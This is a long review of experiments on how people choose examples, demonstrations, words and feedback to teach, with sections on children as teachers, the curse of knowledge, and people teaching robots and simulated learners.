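The researchers worked out this elegant explanation only after seeing what people did, and it doesn't explain the linear strategy, which was just as common as the extreme one. A simpler explanation for avoiding the boundary is that teachers weren't sure of their own labels there. People sometimes gave objects near the boundary labels that were inconsistent with the order they had placed them in. Someone who can't decide whether a cushion is graspable has good reason not to use it as an example, whatever the learner knows about features.

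The theory predicts that teachers will start at the boundary if the objects have no irrelevant features. Khan and colleagues left testing this prediction for later work. They do mention some evidence that starting with clear cases helps learners. In a study by McCandliss and colleagues, Japanese listeners got better at telling the English "r" and "l" apart if their training started with exaggerated versions of the two sounds.

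### Rectangles and semicircles

Shafto and colleagues devised a game that comes close to the missing test. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and places points to help a learner guess where it is. A computer marks each point as inside or outside the rectangle. The points have no colour or age to distract the learner, and the teacher knows each point's label for certain.

Eighteen students each taught 30 rectangles, using two points for each. After adjusting for area, 87 per cent of the points they placed inside the rectangles were in the corners. Of the points they placed outside, 97 per cent were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, again adjusted for area.

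So people do choose examples near a boundary in some tasks. This fits Khan and colleagues' theory, but it fits the simpler explanation just as well, because the game removed irrelevant features and uncertain labels at the same time. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving teachers photographs with the correct labels already printed on them. If people still started with the extremes, doubt about their own labels could not be the reason.

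An earlier experiment by Avrahami and colleagues (1997) suggests that teachers' choices also depend on how easily learners could confuse the examples. People taught categories of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. They preferred positive examples and tended to choose shapes well away from the boundary. Neighbouring shapes were hard to tell apart, so a learner could easily have mistaken a borderline example for a member of the other category. Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching predicts a similar pattern once it allows for such mistakes. However, Shafto and colleagues added this allowance to explain a known result. A better test would be to measure how often people confuse the shapes and use that to predict the teachers' choices.

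Children also understand that a set of examples should cover the category. In a study described by Shafto and colleagues, Rhodes and colleagues (2010) told 6-year-olds a new fact, such as that dogs have a four-chambered heart. To teach this to someone else, the children preferred to show a golden retriever, a dalmatian and a collie rather than three dalmatians.

### What learners make of chosen examples

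Shafto and colleagues also had people play the learner in the rectangle game. When they saw two inside points, learners who had been told that a teacher chose the points drew tight rectangles around them, but those who were not learning from a teacher's examples did not.

A weakness of this comparison is that the two groups had different examples as well as different instructions, because people in the second group picked the points themselves and then found out whether each point was inside. When one point was inside and the other outside, only learners who had already played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner.

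The researchers separated examples from instructions in their second experiment, on line lengths. Twenty-eight students looked at 27 cards, each with a line between 8 and 22 millimetres long, and chose three to teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one. Picking three cards at random would produce such a set only 18 per cent of the time. Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching fitted the choices far better than random sampling (χ²(1) = 69.04, p < .001).

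Another 84 people then saw three lines and rated how likely lines of other lengths were to belong to the same category. Some saw lines that a teacher had chosen and others saw a random selection. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the selection was random. Ho and colleagues used the same design for their recordings of doing and showing.

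People who thought a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths (F(1,80) = 10.70, p < .005). The standardised difference works out at about 0.7, which is fairly large. The effect did not detectably depend on whether a teacher had actually chosen the lines.

To see why a narrower range makes sense, suppose a teacher shows the shortest line, the longest and one of average length. Their lengths have a standard deviation of about 7 millimetres, compared with 3.4 for the full set. A literal learner who treats them as a random sample will think the lines vary about twice as much as they do. A pragmatic learner realises that the teacher picked the extremes on purpose, and won't expect many lines beyond them. These helpful examples could therefore mislead a learner who doesn't know that someone is teaching.

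This result is much clearer than the one from the coloured tiles, where being told about teaching made people only slightly more accurate. But Shafto and colleagues measured how widely people generalised, and did not report whether the answers were more accurate. People who saw randomly selected examples but believed a teacher had chosen them drew the narrowest conclusions, as the model predicted.

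### Which switch to press

In a third experiment, Shafto and colleagues asked people to teach how three things affect one another. For example, a switch might turn on both a lamp and a fan, or it might turn on only the lamp, which then turns on the fan. The teacher can twice choose any one of the three to turn on, and the learner sees what happens.

In the first arrangement, no pair of choices fully identifies the arrangement, and the model ranks turning on the switch twice highest. In the second, the teacher should turn on the switch and then the lamp, to show that the lamp can start the fan by itself. Thirty students taught these two arrangements and a third in which two causes share an effect. The model's predictions correlated with the students' choices at 0.94 to 0.97, but each correlation compares only six possible pairs.

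Learners then saw printed results and rated 12 possible arrangements. In one case, somebody had turned on the switch twice, and the lamp and fan had come on both times. This would happen if the switch controlled both directly, or if it controlled only the lamp and the lamp started the fan. But a teacher who wanted to show that the lamp starts the fan would have turned on the lamp, so a pragmatic learner should conclude that the switch controls both directly.

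In two ambiguous cases of this kind, learners who knew that a teacher had made the choices leaned further towards this answer than learners who thought the person had been exploring. The difference was clear among learners who had already played the teacher (p < .01) and borderline among those who had not (p = .054). In two other cases, something unexpected had happened, such as the switch working once and then failing. In those cases, only learners who had already played the teacher drew the conclusion that the model predicts.

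This may help explain why telling learners that a teacher chose the examples has such uneven effects. Knowing this is useful only if the learner can work out what else the teacher might have chosen, which is probably easier for people who have just had to choose examples themselves.

### Falling short of the best set

People's choices in these games resemble good teaching, but games with two or three examples give them few chances to make mistakes. Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, set a harder task and compared people with the best possible teacher. Participants taught a robot called Simon the concept "house" by arranging two paper shapes, each with a colour, a form and a size. A house was a pink triangle above a square of any colour, and either piece could be any size, so only three of the six features mattered.

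The teaching dimension here is 5, and the best strategy shows why:

1. Show a house. Any combination of its six features might be what makes it one, which leaves 64 possible rules.
2. Show another house with all three irrelevant features changed. This rules those features out and leaves 8 rules.
3. Show three things that are not houses, each differing from a house in just one relevant feature. Each halves the number of rules, to 4, then 2, then 1.

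A non-house that differs in two relevant features is less useful, because the learner can't tell which difference mattered. If the teacher showed it right after the two houses, it would cut the 8 rules only to 6.

Of the 24 people who taught the physical robot, 22 started with a house. Only 2 ever changed all three irrelevant features at once, and only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as possible. The 6 people who narrowed the robot's options to a single rule needed about 11 examples on average.

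In a second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated Simon "house" and then "ice cream". Before the second concept, the researchers asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible and explained the best strategy to the other half.

| Result | Physical robot, no advice | Simulated robot, no advice | Asked to be brief | Told the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the robot with one rule | 6 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
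| Robot classified everything correctly | 14 of 24 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average classification score over the first five examples (best possible 0.82) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The first two rows show that how well people taught depends heavily on the standard used. Simon classified objects by a majority vote among the remaining rules, so it could classify every object correctly while several rules were still possible. The two houses in the best strategy are enough to achieve this. By this more practical standard, most people taught the simulated robot well without any advice, though they used three times as many examples as necessary.

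Explaining the strategy made teaching faster than asking for brevity did, and the difference in the classification score was significant. The explanation did not help more people reach a single rule. Only 1 person in 10 managed the five-example sequence. Most of the others understood that a negative example should differ in one feature, but then kept changing the same one. Someone who had shown that an ice cream can't have a pink cone might then show that it can't have a green one, which gave Simon no new information.

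Participants who followed the strategy took about 18 seconds over each example or question, compared with 10 before the advice. But they needed far fewer of them, so the total time to correct classification fell from about 86 seconds to 56. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everyone taught the ice cream second.

### Choosing which route to show

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended the comparison to routes across a map. Eighty people recruited online taught a robot how to travel on another planet. Participants picked only the starting square, and the program drew the best route from there. The experiment therefore measured which demonstration people chose, since they could not add detours or exaggerate.

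On one map, dark ground used ten times as much battery as light ground, and the robot had to work out how bad the dark ground was using inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a short route crosses 2 dark squares and a long one crosses 4 light squares. Someone who takes the long route shows only that a dark square is more than twice as bad as a light one. If the long route crosses 18 light squares and they still take it, a dark square must be more than nine times as bad. The most informative starting point is therefore one where the two routes are almost equally good.

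This corresponds to showing the two objects at the boundary. It works because the robot already knows that only the type of ground matters.

In simulations on two of the tasks, it took about 16 times as many demonstrations to teach the robot equally well from randomly chosen starting points as from well-chosen ones. On the other two tasks, it took about 8 times as many.

Only 5 of the 40 people who received no advice gave an optimal set of demonstrations. Another 40 read that a route is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good options, and 17 of them did so. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01, calculated from the published counts). The advice was the same for all four tasks, so people had to work out how to apply it to each one.

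The researchers also measured how many reward functions the robot still could not rule out. Advice reduced this number in every task, but the published statistics show a significant difference only in the task where dark ground carried a penalty. In that task, the average share of reward functions still possible fell from 54 to 30 per cent. The best demonstration would have left less than 0.1 per cent. Some people assumed that the longest route was the most informative, and others started so close to the goal that the robot could learn little.

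### Advice that suits the learner

For many learning problems, nobody has found an efficient way to compute the best examples to teach with. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, therefore also tested the rule of thumb of choosing examples close to the boundary between the categories. Across four online experiments in three kinds of task, people taught better with guidance, either a step-by-step strategy or this simpler rule.

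They argue that people's natural way of teaching probably suits human learners, so there is no reason to expect it to suit every machine. One of their learners stored the examples and gave each new item the label of the most similar one. Suppose such a learner has to judge graspability on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true boundary is at 0.7. If a teacher shows it only the two extremes, it will put the boundary halfway between them and misjudge everything from 0.5 to 0.7. Two examples at 0.69 and 0.71 would prevent this.

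But if the same learner also counts colour, age and price when it judges similarity, it will learn almost nothing about graspability from two examples that barely differ in it. The boundary rule would then be a poor way to teach, and people would be right to start with a toothbrush, as some did.

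## Telling instead of showing

A teacher who can talk doesn't have to rely on examples. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with chess. Dragging a rook along a row and then a column shows the learner two legal moves. Saying "Rooks move along rows and columns" states the rule, so the learner has no reason to wonder whether a rook must always travel four squares.

Researchers can assign some teachers to demonstrate and others to talk, then compare how well each method works. This design can't reveal which method teachers prefer, because they don't get to choose.

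### Teaching a rule about coloured shapes

Sumers and colleagues paired people online for a game about objects that were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. Each corner of the screen held five objects, and each object was worth plus or minus one point. Both players saw the objects, but only the teacher saw their values.

In each of ten rounds, the learner had 30 seconds to plan and 8 seconds to collect objects. The teacher then either replayed the same level while the learner watched, or sent written messages that the learner couldn't answer. At the end, the learner judged all eight kinds of object. In the first experiment, 208 pairs finished all ten rounds.

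Learners answered more accurately when their teachers wrote to them (coefficient 0.38, p < .0001), and this advantage grew as the rules became more complex (interaction 0.11, p < .001). The table gives an example of each kind of rule, with a complexity score based on the length of its logical description. The odds ratios are calculated from the published coefficients, and the advantage is assumed to grow steadily with complexity.

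| Complexity | Example of a rule | Odds ratio, telling compared with showing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue objects are good | 1.2 |
| 4 | Solid pink and hollow blue objects are good | 2.3 |
| 6 | Triangles are good, except hollow blue ones, and so are hollow pink squares | 3.6 |

The teacher's method made little difference for the simplest rules, but for the most complex ones, an odds ratio of 3.6 would raise accuracy from 50 to 78 per cent.

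Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on simpler rules than those who read messages, though the evidence for this is weak (p = .045). A simpler rule can still work quite well. Under the most complex rule in the table, a learner who decides that triangles are good is still right about six of the eight kinds of object. Under the intermediate rule, any rule based on a single feature is right about only four, which is no better than guessing. Sumers and colleagues point out that some teachers may have simplified the rule on purpose to help the learner score well.

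In a second experiment, which 284 pairs completed, the researchers hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers. These teachers knew which objects were good but couldn't write "blue ones", so they wrote messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative". Hiding the features hurt teaching by language much more than teaching by demonstration (interaction 0.34, p < .001). With the conditions coded as in the first experiment, the odds ratio between telling and showing was about four times as large when teachers could see the features as when they couldn't.

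The teachers who couldn't see the features could still have told learners a great deal, and one of them listed the value of every object in every round. But this was laborious, and although these teachers sent more text than those who could see the features, their learners learned less. Even with the simplest rules, their learners scored lower over the ten rounds than learners who watched demonstrations.

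*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) found a similar pattern in an earlier version of the game. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles added points, squares took them away and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined how many points were added or taken away. The table shows the average final scores of 164 pairs. The highest possible score was 186.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw values, shapes and colours | Teacher saw only values |
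|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes and colours were about as useful as having no teacher.

Telling had no clear advantage over showing here, even though the rule was complex and even when teachers saw everything. This may be because this study measured points, whereas the 2023 study asked about every kind of object. A learner who knows only that circles are good can score reasonably well. Sumers and colleagues estimated from the learners' choices that those who watched demonstrations had learned to value circles in general. They estimated that only those who read messages from teachers with a full view gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. But many of these teachers wrote about pink circles straight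 away and mentioned the worthless triangles late or never.

### Demonstrators who simply played well

Most demonstrations in these games looked like ordinary good play. In the second experiment of 2023, 1,078 of 1,430 demonstrations (75 per cent) earned the highest possible score for the level.

Those three quarters of the demonstrations could still have included teaching, because several routes can earn the same points and a teacher can choose the clearest. On the second level, most demonstrators collected five good objects in one corner and then headed as far as they could towards the next best one. They may have wanted to point it out to the learner or just been trying to score again.

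The 2020 study strengthens the result because teachers could pick up a bad object to teach their partner something without losing anything. Both partners knew that points earned in a demonstration wouldn't count. Most teachers still played for the highest score, and their totals did not differ detectably from those of people who saw the values and played alone (p = .35). The researchers also searched the lower-scoring demonstrations for signs of teaching, such as collecting a single object to reveal its value, but found no clear strategy.

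People showing a task on the grid of coloured tiles took detours to inform a partner, but teachers in the 2020 game did not. Incentives don't explain the difference. The teachers' bonus in the 2020 game depended only on the learner's score, whereas demonstrators on the grid also earned points for themselves. If anything, the teachers in the 2020 game had more reason to give up points to teach.

Time probably explains part of the difference. In the 2020 game, eight seconds was only enough to visit one corner, so a teacher who stopped to make a point about one object had less time to show others. Demonstrators on the grid had time for long detours.

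How much a learner can infer from watching someone simply do the task probably matters more. On the coloured tiles, the shortest safe route might cross only white tiles, so the learner would find out nothing about orange or blue. In the object game, playing well means picking up good objects and passing over bad ones. Suppose pink objects are good, the learner knows that only one feature matters, and the best corner holds five pink objects with random shapes and fills. One demonstration is then enough to identify the rule, unless the five objects also share a shape or a fill, which happens about 12 per cent of the time.

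A detour could also mislead a literal learner. In the object game, a teacher who picks up a bad object to show that it is bad may convince such a learner that it is good. On the tiles, demonstrators looped over colours that were safe, so even a literal learner would draw the right conclusion.

But good play teaches complicated rules less well. If solid pink and hollow blue objects are good, a learner watching the teacher in a corner full of good objects never sees what to do with a solid blue one. In a mixed corner, the teacher would earn fewer points, but the learner could watch her avoid the bad objects. A teacher who planned around the learner's beliefs should therefore give up points more often when the rule is harder. In the 2023 experiment, the share of top-scoring demonstrations did not differ significantly between conditions, which included both simple and intermediate rules (p =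 .213).

These teachers may not have noticed that anything was missing. At intermediate complexity, teachers who demonstrated rated the game easy, while their learners rated it hard. Teachers and learners who used language both rated it easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when she couldn't.

The two sets of results are compatible if people depart from good play mainly when it would obviously fail to inform the learner. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, but it can be tested. If it is right, teachers should start giving up points in levels designed so that the highest-scoring corner reveals nothing about the rule.

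### When words are enough

People can also pass on a concept in words alone. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), a teacher learned to recognise an invented species by clicking on 50 pictures of creatures to see which belonged to it. She then described the species to a student in an online chat, where both could write freely. Finally, each sorted 50 new pictures.

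The students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers, although they had seen none of the original pictures. They also picked up their teachers' mistakes. A student's answers differed from her own teacher's on about 11 of the 50 pictures, compared with about 13.5 for other teachers of the same concept.

Most of the messages about the concepts contained general statements, such as "they have saber teeth" or "all morseths have long whiskers". Teachers seldom described individual creatures. Of the 2,763 relevant messages, 1,751 came after the teacher's opening explanation, so much of the teaching happened in conversation. The one-way chat in Sumers and colleagues' games ruled out such exchanges and may have put language at a disadvantage.

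Chopra and colleagues also report that learning from language took 57 seconds less than learning from examples. This figure overstates the advantage of language, because the researchers timed only typing, not reading, and the teachers had to click on all 50 pictures whether or not they needed to. The examples were also mostly random, so the study compares telling with unaided learning rather than with demonstrations chosen to be helpful.

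The whole advantage of language might come from ready-made words, such as "blue", "triangle" and "whiskers" in English. Students in the chat study did worse when their teachers missed the obvious word, as when one teacher described bugs without wings as "like a worm". *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (Yu, Goodman and Mu, 2023) examined this explanation with pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own signals. The networks learned which colours and shapes of object were valuable. A teacher could send either ten symbols or two demonstrations, each showing the best choice among three objects.

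Demonstrations worked better when there were only three colours and three shapes, and symbols worked better as the number rose to six of each. Language can therefore have an advantage even without an existing vocabulary. But the limit of two demonstrations probably contributed to that advantage. Two choices among three objects have only nine possible outcomes, while the number of ways to assign the values rises from 36 to 518,400. To distinguish more than nine possibilities, a student would have to draw conclusions from which examples the teacher picked.

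Physical skills are harder to teach with words. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* reports an experiment in which people who learned to make stone tools from a teacher who only spoke performed about as well as people who had no instruction. Adding speech to gestures improved neither learners' tools nor their satisfaction with the teaching. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, cite three experiments, including this one, in which verbal teaching did not pass on stone tool-making more efficiently, and one in which it did.

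### What people choose

According to Brandl and colleagues' review, when 3-year-olds in industrialised societies teach another child a game, they mostly demonstrate or physically step in, and add short commands. At 5 and 6, children rely more on spoken explanations and get better at combining words with gestures.

This shift goes along with a growing understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. A child who doesn't realise that her friend has misunderstood a rule has little reason to explain it. But explaining also takes self-control and memory. In a study by Davis-Unger and Carlson, which Brandl and colleagues describe, US children between 3½ and 5½ taught a board game to an adult. Tests of attention, memory and self-control predicted the quality of their teaching better than tests of understanding other minds did.

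The timing of the shift also varies between societies. In rural Vanuatu, children up to age 8 mainly taught a game by letting the other child take part and giving short commands. Verbal explanations became common only from age 9. Maya children who look after younger siblings also begin with commands, and explain more from about 6 or 7. Brandl and colleagues argue that children learn to teach the way others have taught them.

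Adults' choices fit this argument. When caregivers taught a game to their own child, those in the United States took the lead and guided the child, while those in Vanuatu tended to share the task. Quechua caregivers in Peru traditionally teach mostly by silent demonstration, but those with more years of schooling use more verbal instruction. They may have learned this in the classroom, but schooling often comes with other changes, such as different work, that could also explain the difference.

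The subject being taught also matters. Sumers and colleagues note that demonstration is widespread in music, dance, cooking, sport and medical training, even though these fields have large specialised vocabularies. Teachers in these fields can combine demonstration with words. A cooking teacher can show how gently to fold egg whites while explaining that this keeps the air in.

A few words can also clarify what a demonstration leaves unclear. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit* describes how children copy unnecessary actions more faithfully after hearing "this is how we do it" than after "this is how she always does it". The grandmother who taps her jars could use one of these sentences to tell her grandson whether he should tap them too.

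Experiments that assign teachers to either demonstration or words miss the benefits of combining them. Research in schools often has the opposite gap. *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs* points out that most school studies compare words alone with words and pictures together, so they can't show how well pictures alone would work. The 2020 study by Sumers and colleagues suggests demonstrating first to convey the general idea, then using words to correct specific mistakes, but it did not test this order.

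### Rewards and punishments as messages

Teachers also respond to what learners do, and Gärdenfors notes that the response can be just a nod. Such feedback can work as an incentive or as a message. A dog that gets a biscuit for walking towards the house may do it again to get another biscuit, or may conclude that its owner wants it to walk towards the house.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to tell whether people use rewards as signals or as incentives. Suppose a dog earns a biscuit for every step along the path towards the house and nothing for every step back. If it takes biscuits as a sign that it is right, it will go into the house. If it only wants biscuits, it will do better by walking back and forth forever, earning one on each round trip. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive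 reward cycle, and someone who uses biscuits as incentives should avoid creating one.

In their first experiment, 39 people trained 24 cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. Participants saw each dog take one step and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would enjoy various sequences, such as two scoldings followed by two rounds of praise. Based on these judgements and their responses, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle that a reward-seeking dog would benefit from repeating.

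Praise might seem more like a message than a shock does, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people and two feedback scales. Of the 40 people who could give only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, 36 created a cycle, as did 35 of the 40 who could give only scolding and praise.

These teachers might have wanted to provide incentives but failed to notice the loops. Each step was supposedly taken by a different dog, so the teachers didn't have to think about how much one dog could earn over a whole walk. Ho and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which people trained a single dog that improved over time, or taught computer learners that actually responded to their feedback. People in these experiments still tended to use feedback as a message rather than as an incentive.

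People used rewards and punishments to mean different things. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded steps in the right direction and punished other steps, as the message account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that this second group may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the complete route. Both groups relied on a pragmatic learner, one that would consider why it had been rewarded.

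People seem to expect the same of punishment between humans. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it gets the message across.

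## How well people adapt their teaching to the learner, including a machine

Adapting to a learner means changing a demonstration according to what that learner knows, can do or recently got wrong. A father who slows down whenever he ties a shoe in front of a child has a teaching style, but he is adapting if he slows down at the second loop because his daughter dropped the lace there yesterday.

Most of the people who taught a robot about graspable objects began with a very clear example, but they might have done so for anyone. To distinguish adaptation from a teacher's usual style, researchers can keep the task the same and change only the learner, or what the teacher believes about the learner. Teachers can only adapt to the learner they imagine, so a teacher who underestimates what a pupil knows may adapt carefully and still bore the pupil.

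### Children as teachers

In *Children's Pedagogical Competence and Child-to-Child Knowledge Transmission*, Qiu and Moll (2022) argue that theories of how culture spreads have overlooked how much children learn from other children. They describe children's teaching as selective and sensitive to the learner.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, in which Gweon, Shafto and Schulz gave 80 children aged 4 to 6 toys with 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. Each child pressed all the buttons on four toys and marked the working ones with magnets. The child then had to show the green toy to Elmo, a puppet who had never seen it and supposedly spoke no English. For half the children, Elmo had sat at the table while they explored the other three toys, so he could have learned that toys like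 this have three working buttons. For the rest, he arrived afterwards.

| | Elmo had watched | Elmo had not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 5 and 6: pressed all 20 buttons | 5 of 20 children | 14 of 20 children |
| Aged 5 and 6: average number of buttons pressed | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| Aged 4: pressed all 20 buttons | 8 of 20 children | 8 of 20 children |
| Aged 4: average number of buttons pressed | 10.1 | 12.3 |

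A good teacher has to predict what a learner will assume about the parts she leaves out. Buttons on toys usually do something, so an Elmo puppet who saw three of a toy's 20 buttons play music would expect the other 17 to work too. Pressing all 20 would correct this. In Bonawitz and colleagues' experiment, children who saw an adult demonstrate only a toy's squeaker instead concluded that the toy did nothing else. That toy's hidden functions were all different, so seeing one function gave the children no reason to expect another.

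Among the older children, the standardised difference in the number of buttons pressed was 0.97, which is large. The 4-year-olds also seem to have taught on purpose, since 33 of the 40 pressed either exactly the three working buttons or all 20, but their choice between the two had no detectable connection to what Elmo had seen.

The groups were small, and the evidence that the two ages differed is modest (p = .04). The older children may also have followed a simpler rule. Those Elmo had watched had already pressed 60 buttons in front of him and perhaps felt they had done enough. Researchers could test this by having Elmo watch a child explore toys with different numbers of working buttons. He would then learn nothing about the green toy, so a child thinking about his beliefs should still press all 20 of its buttons.

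Children also adjust their demonstrations to the learner's goals and ability. In *From Exploration to Instruction*, Gweon and Schulz (2019) had 98 children aged 4 to 6 figure out a confusing toy and then demonstrate it. The children went to more trouble, and gave more informative demonstrations, when the observer wanted to learn about the toy than when he wanted to see what it did. They also did more for an ordinary observer than for an exceptionally intelligent one. When the observer wanted or needed less evidence, the children performed fewer actions than they had while exploring, so they weren't just repeating what they had done to figure out the toy.

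Teachers must also decide what to teach. Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2016), in *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, asked children to choose one of two toys to teach to someone else, and varied how rewarding each toy was and how hard it was to figure out. Children's choices matched a model in which the teacher chooses whatever leaves the learner best off. Stanford News (2019) reports that 5- to 7-year-olds chose to teach things that were rewarding and hard for the learner to discover alone.

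A lesson helps more when the toy is harder to work out alone. A friend who will play with both toys anyway might need one minute to work out the first and ten to work out the second. Teaching her the second would then save nine minutes more than teaching her the first. If she would give up after five minutes, the lesson would help even more, because without it she would never enjoy the second toy.

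A child might choose the right thing to teach without thinking about the learner. Gweon and colleagues cite a study by Ronfard, Was and Harris in which children tended to teach what they had been unable to discover for themselves. Children's own difficulties are a good guide if the learner is similar to them, but mislead them if the learner is much older or younger.

All these experiments measured what children did or chose when the learner's needs were clear from the start. In ordinary teaching, those needs often become clear only when the learner makes a mistake. Ronfard and Corriveau (2016) found that between the ages of 3 and 5, children get better at inferring from a mistake what someone doesn't know. Their teaching strategies also change over this period, and so does how much they teach in response to mistakes.

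This parallel suggests that understanding the learner's mind improves teaching, but both could improve with age. The same problem affects *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, a study of siblings in China. It tested the child teachers' theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Their scores accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in how much they used cognitive teaching strategies in a mathematical and spatial task, and 44 per cent in a language task. These relationships are very strong for a psychological test, but the analysis included no other predictor, such as the child's age or self-control, and the published statistics imply only about 34 child teachers.

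### What adults miss

Adults can think about a learner's beliefs when they choose examples. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners' beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 people while they chose examples to teach others the answers to abstract multiple-choice questions. The researchers found that brain areas involved in reasoning about other minds also represented what the learners would believe.

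But this kind of reasoning takes effort. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* points out that teachers can rely on rules of thumb instead. Even teachers who think hard about the learner can misjudge the learner.

Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, measured how wrong teachers can be about what a learner will infer from their examples. They told 20 adults that a machine turned on whenever blocks B and E were both on top, whatever else was there. Each adult then created between 3 and 20 examples, 8.2 on average, for someone who knew nothing about the machine. The adults rated their confidence that a learner would discover the rule at 6.05 out of 7 on average, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

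The researchers showed each teacher's examples to ten new people, 200 learners in all. They predicted whether the machine would turn on for each of the 31 possible combinations of blocks. Only half the learners made at most one mistake.

The other half were right 70.6 per cent of the time. A learner who answered "off" every time would have scored 74 per cent, because only 8 of the 31 combinations contain both B and E. Many in this half may therefore have understood very little, although Aboody and colleagues regard their score as partial learning because it is well above chance.

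In their explanations, 104 of the 200 learners described the rule correctly, and 42 thought that some other combination of blocks was responsible. Another 45 described a different kind of rule. Some thought the distance between the blocks mattered, and others thought the blocks had to spell an English word, which is understandable because B and E spell "be".

Aboody and colleagues used a version of Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching to test whether the teachers had chosen bad examples or had overlooked some of the learners' ideas. They gave the examples to simulated learners with different sets of possible rules. When the set contained only simple rules, such as "B and E" or "B or E", the learner gave the right rule a probability of at least 95 per cent after seeing the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When the set also included mixed rules, such as "B, together with either E or C",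 the examples of only 5 teachers were enough to reach that level.

For instance, a teacher might show that B and E together turn the machine on and that neither does alone. This rules out every simple alternative. But the learner has never seen B and C together, so the mixed rule remains possible.

Three examples are enough to rule out every alternative built from "and" and "or", including the mixed rules: B and E together turn the machine on, all the blocks except B leave it off, and all the blocks except E leave it off. If the four blocks other than B can't start the machine, no smaller group without B can either, so B is necessary, and the same goes for E. The teachers gave nearly three times as many examples, so laziness doesn't explain their failure. They seem not to have thought of the rules they needed to exclude. A teacher could have ruled out the spelling theory by showing that B,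 A and D leave the machine off, but only if it occurred to her that someone might read the blocks as letters.

In their simulations, Aboody and colleagues also compared their pragmatic learner, which assumed that the examples were chosen to teach, with a literal one, which only discarded the rules that contradicted an example. With simple rules, the pragmatic learner reached 95 per cent certainty from 15 teachers' examples and the literal learner from 13. With mixed rules, the numbers were 5 and 2. Treating the examples as teaching helped, but did not make up for most of what the teachers had missed.

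In a second experiment, another 200 people saw the same examples after learning about two other machines, one that needed a particular block and one that needed three. They predicted the original machine's behaviour better than the first group had. This supports the idea that the examples suited people who already knew what kind of rule to look for, although the extra machines also gave them some practice.

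Psychologists call this problem the curse of knowledge, because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The size of the error is hard to express as one number because a rating of 6 out of 7 is not a probability. If the teachers meant that nearly everyone would learn the rule, they were wrong about half of the learners.

These teachers never met their learners, so they had no answers or mistakes to respond to. Teachers who do meet their learners can still misjudge what they know. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues (2004), in which college students taught 13- and 14-year-olds about blood circulation for up to two hours. The tutors could ask as many questions as they liked, but they still tended to overestimate how much their pupils knew at the end, and sometimes failed to notice or correct misunderstandings.

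### When the learner is a robot

People teaching a child can draw on their own memories of childhood, but they have no similar experience to help them teach a robot. They have to use the robot's behavior to judge what it has learned, and that behavior can be misleading.

Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and classified each by how often the robot learned from the teacher and how often it appeared to. People adapt to signs of understanding even when the robot understands nothing. In three studies where the robots learned nothing, scripted movements and well-timed glances were enough to make people change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing.

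Teachers can also lack signs of real learning. Many robots learn only after the lesson, so the teacher sees no improvement while she is demonstrating. Dallas and colleagues argue that she therefore can't tell which demonstrations would be informative, so she gives less varied ones and the robot learns less. They base this on a review of 20 studies, with no new experiment, that covers both observed behaviour and what people said about the robots. Their explanation is plausible, but the studies differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe their analysis as preliminary.

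If people constantly adjust to a robot's peculiarities, their behaviour may not show how they would prefer to teach. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) therefore removed the interaction. In the study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots learning by trial and error, one to clean up dirt without breaking vases and the other to push a box of medication across a table. After each of six clips, from early, middle and late in training, participants wrote how they would help the robot learn, giving 204 answers in total.

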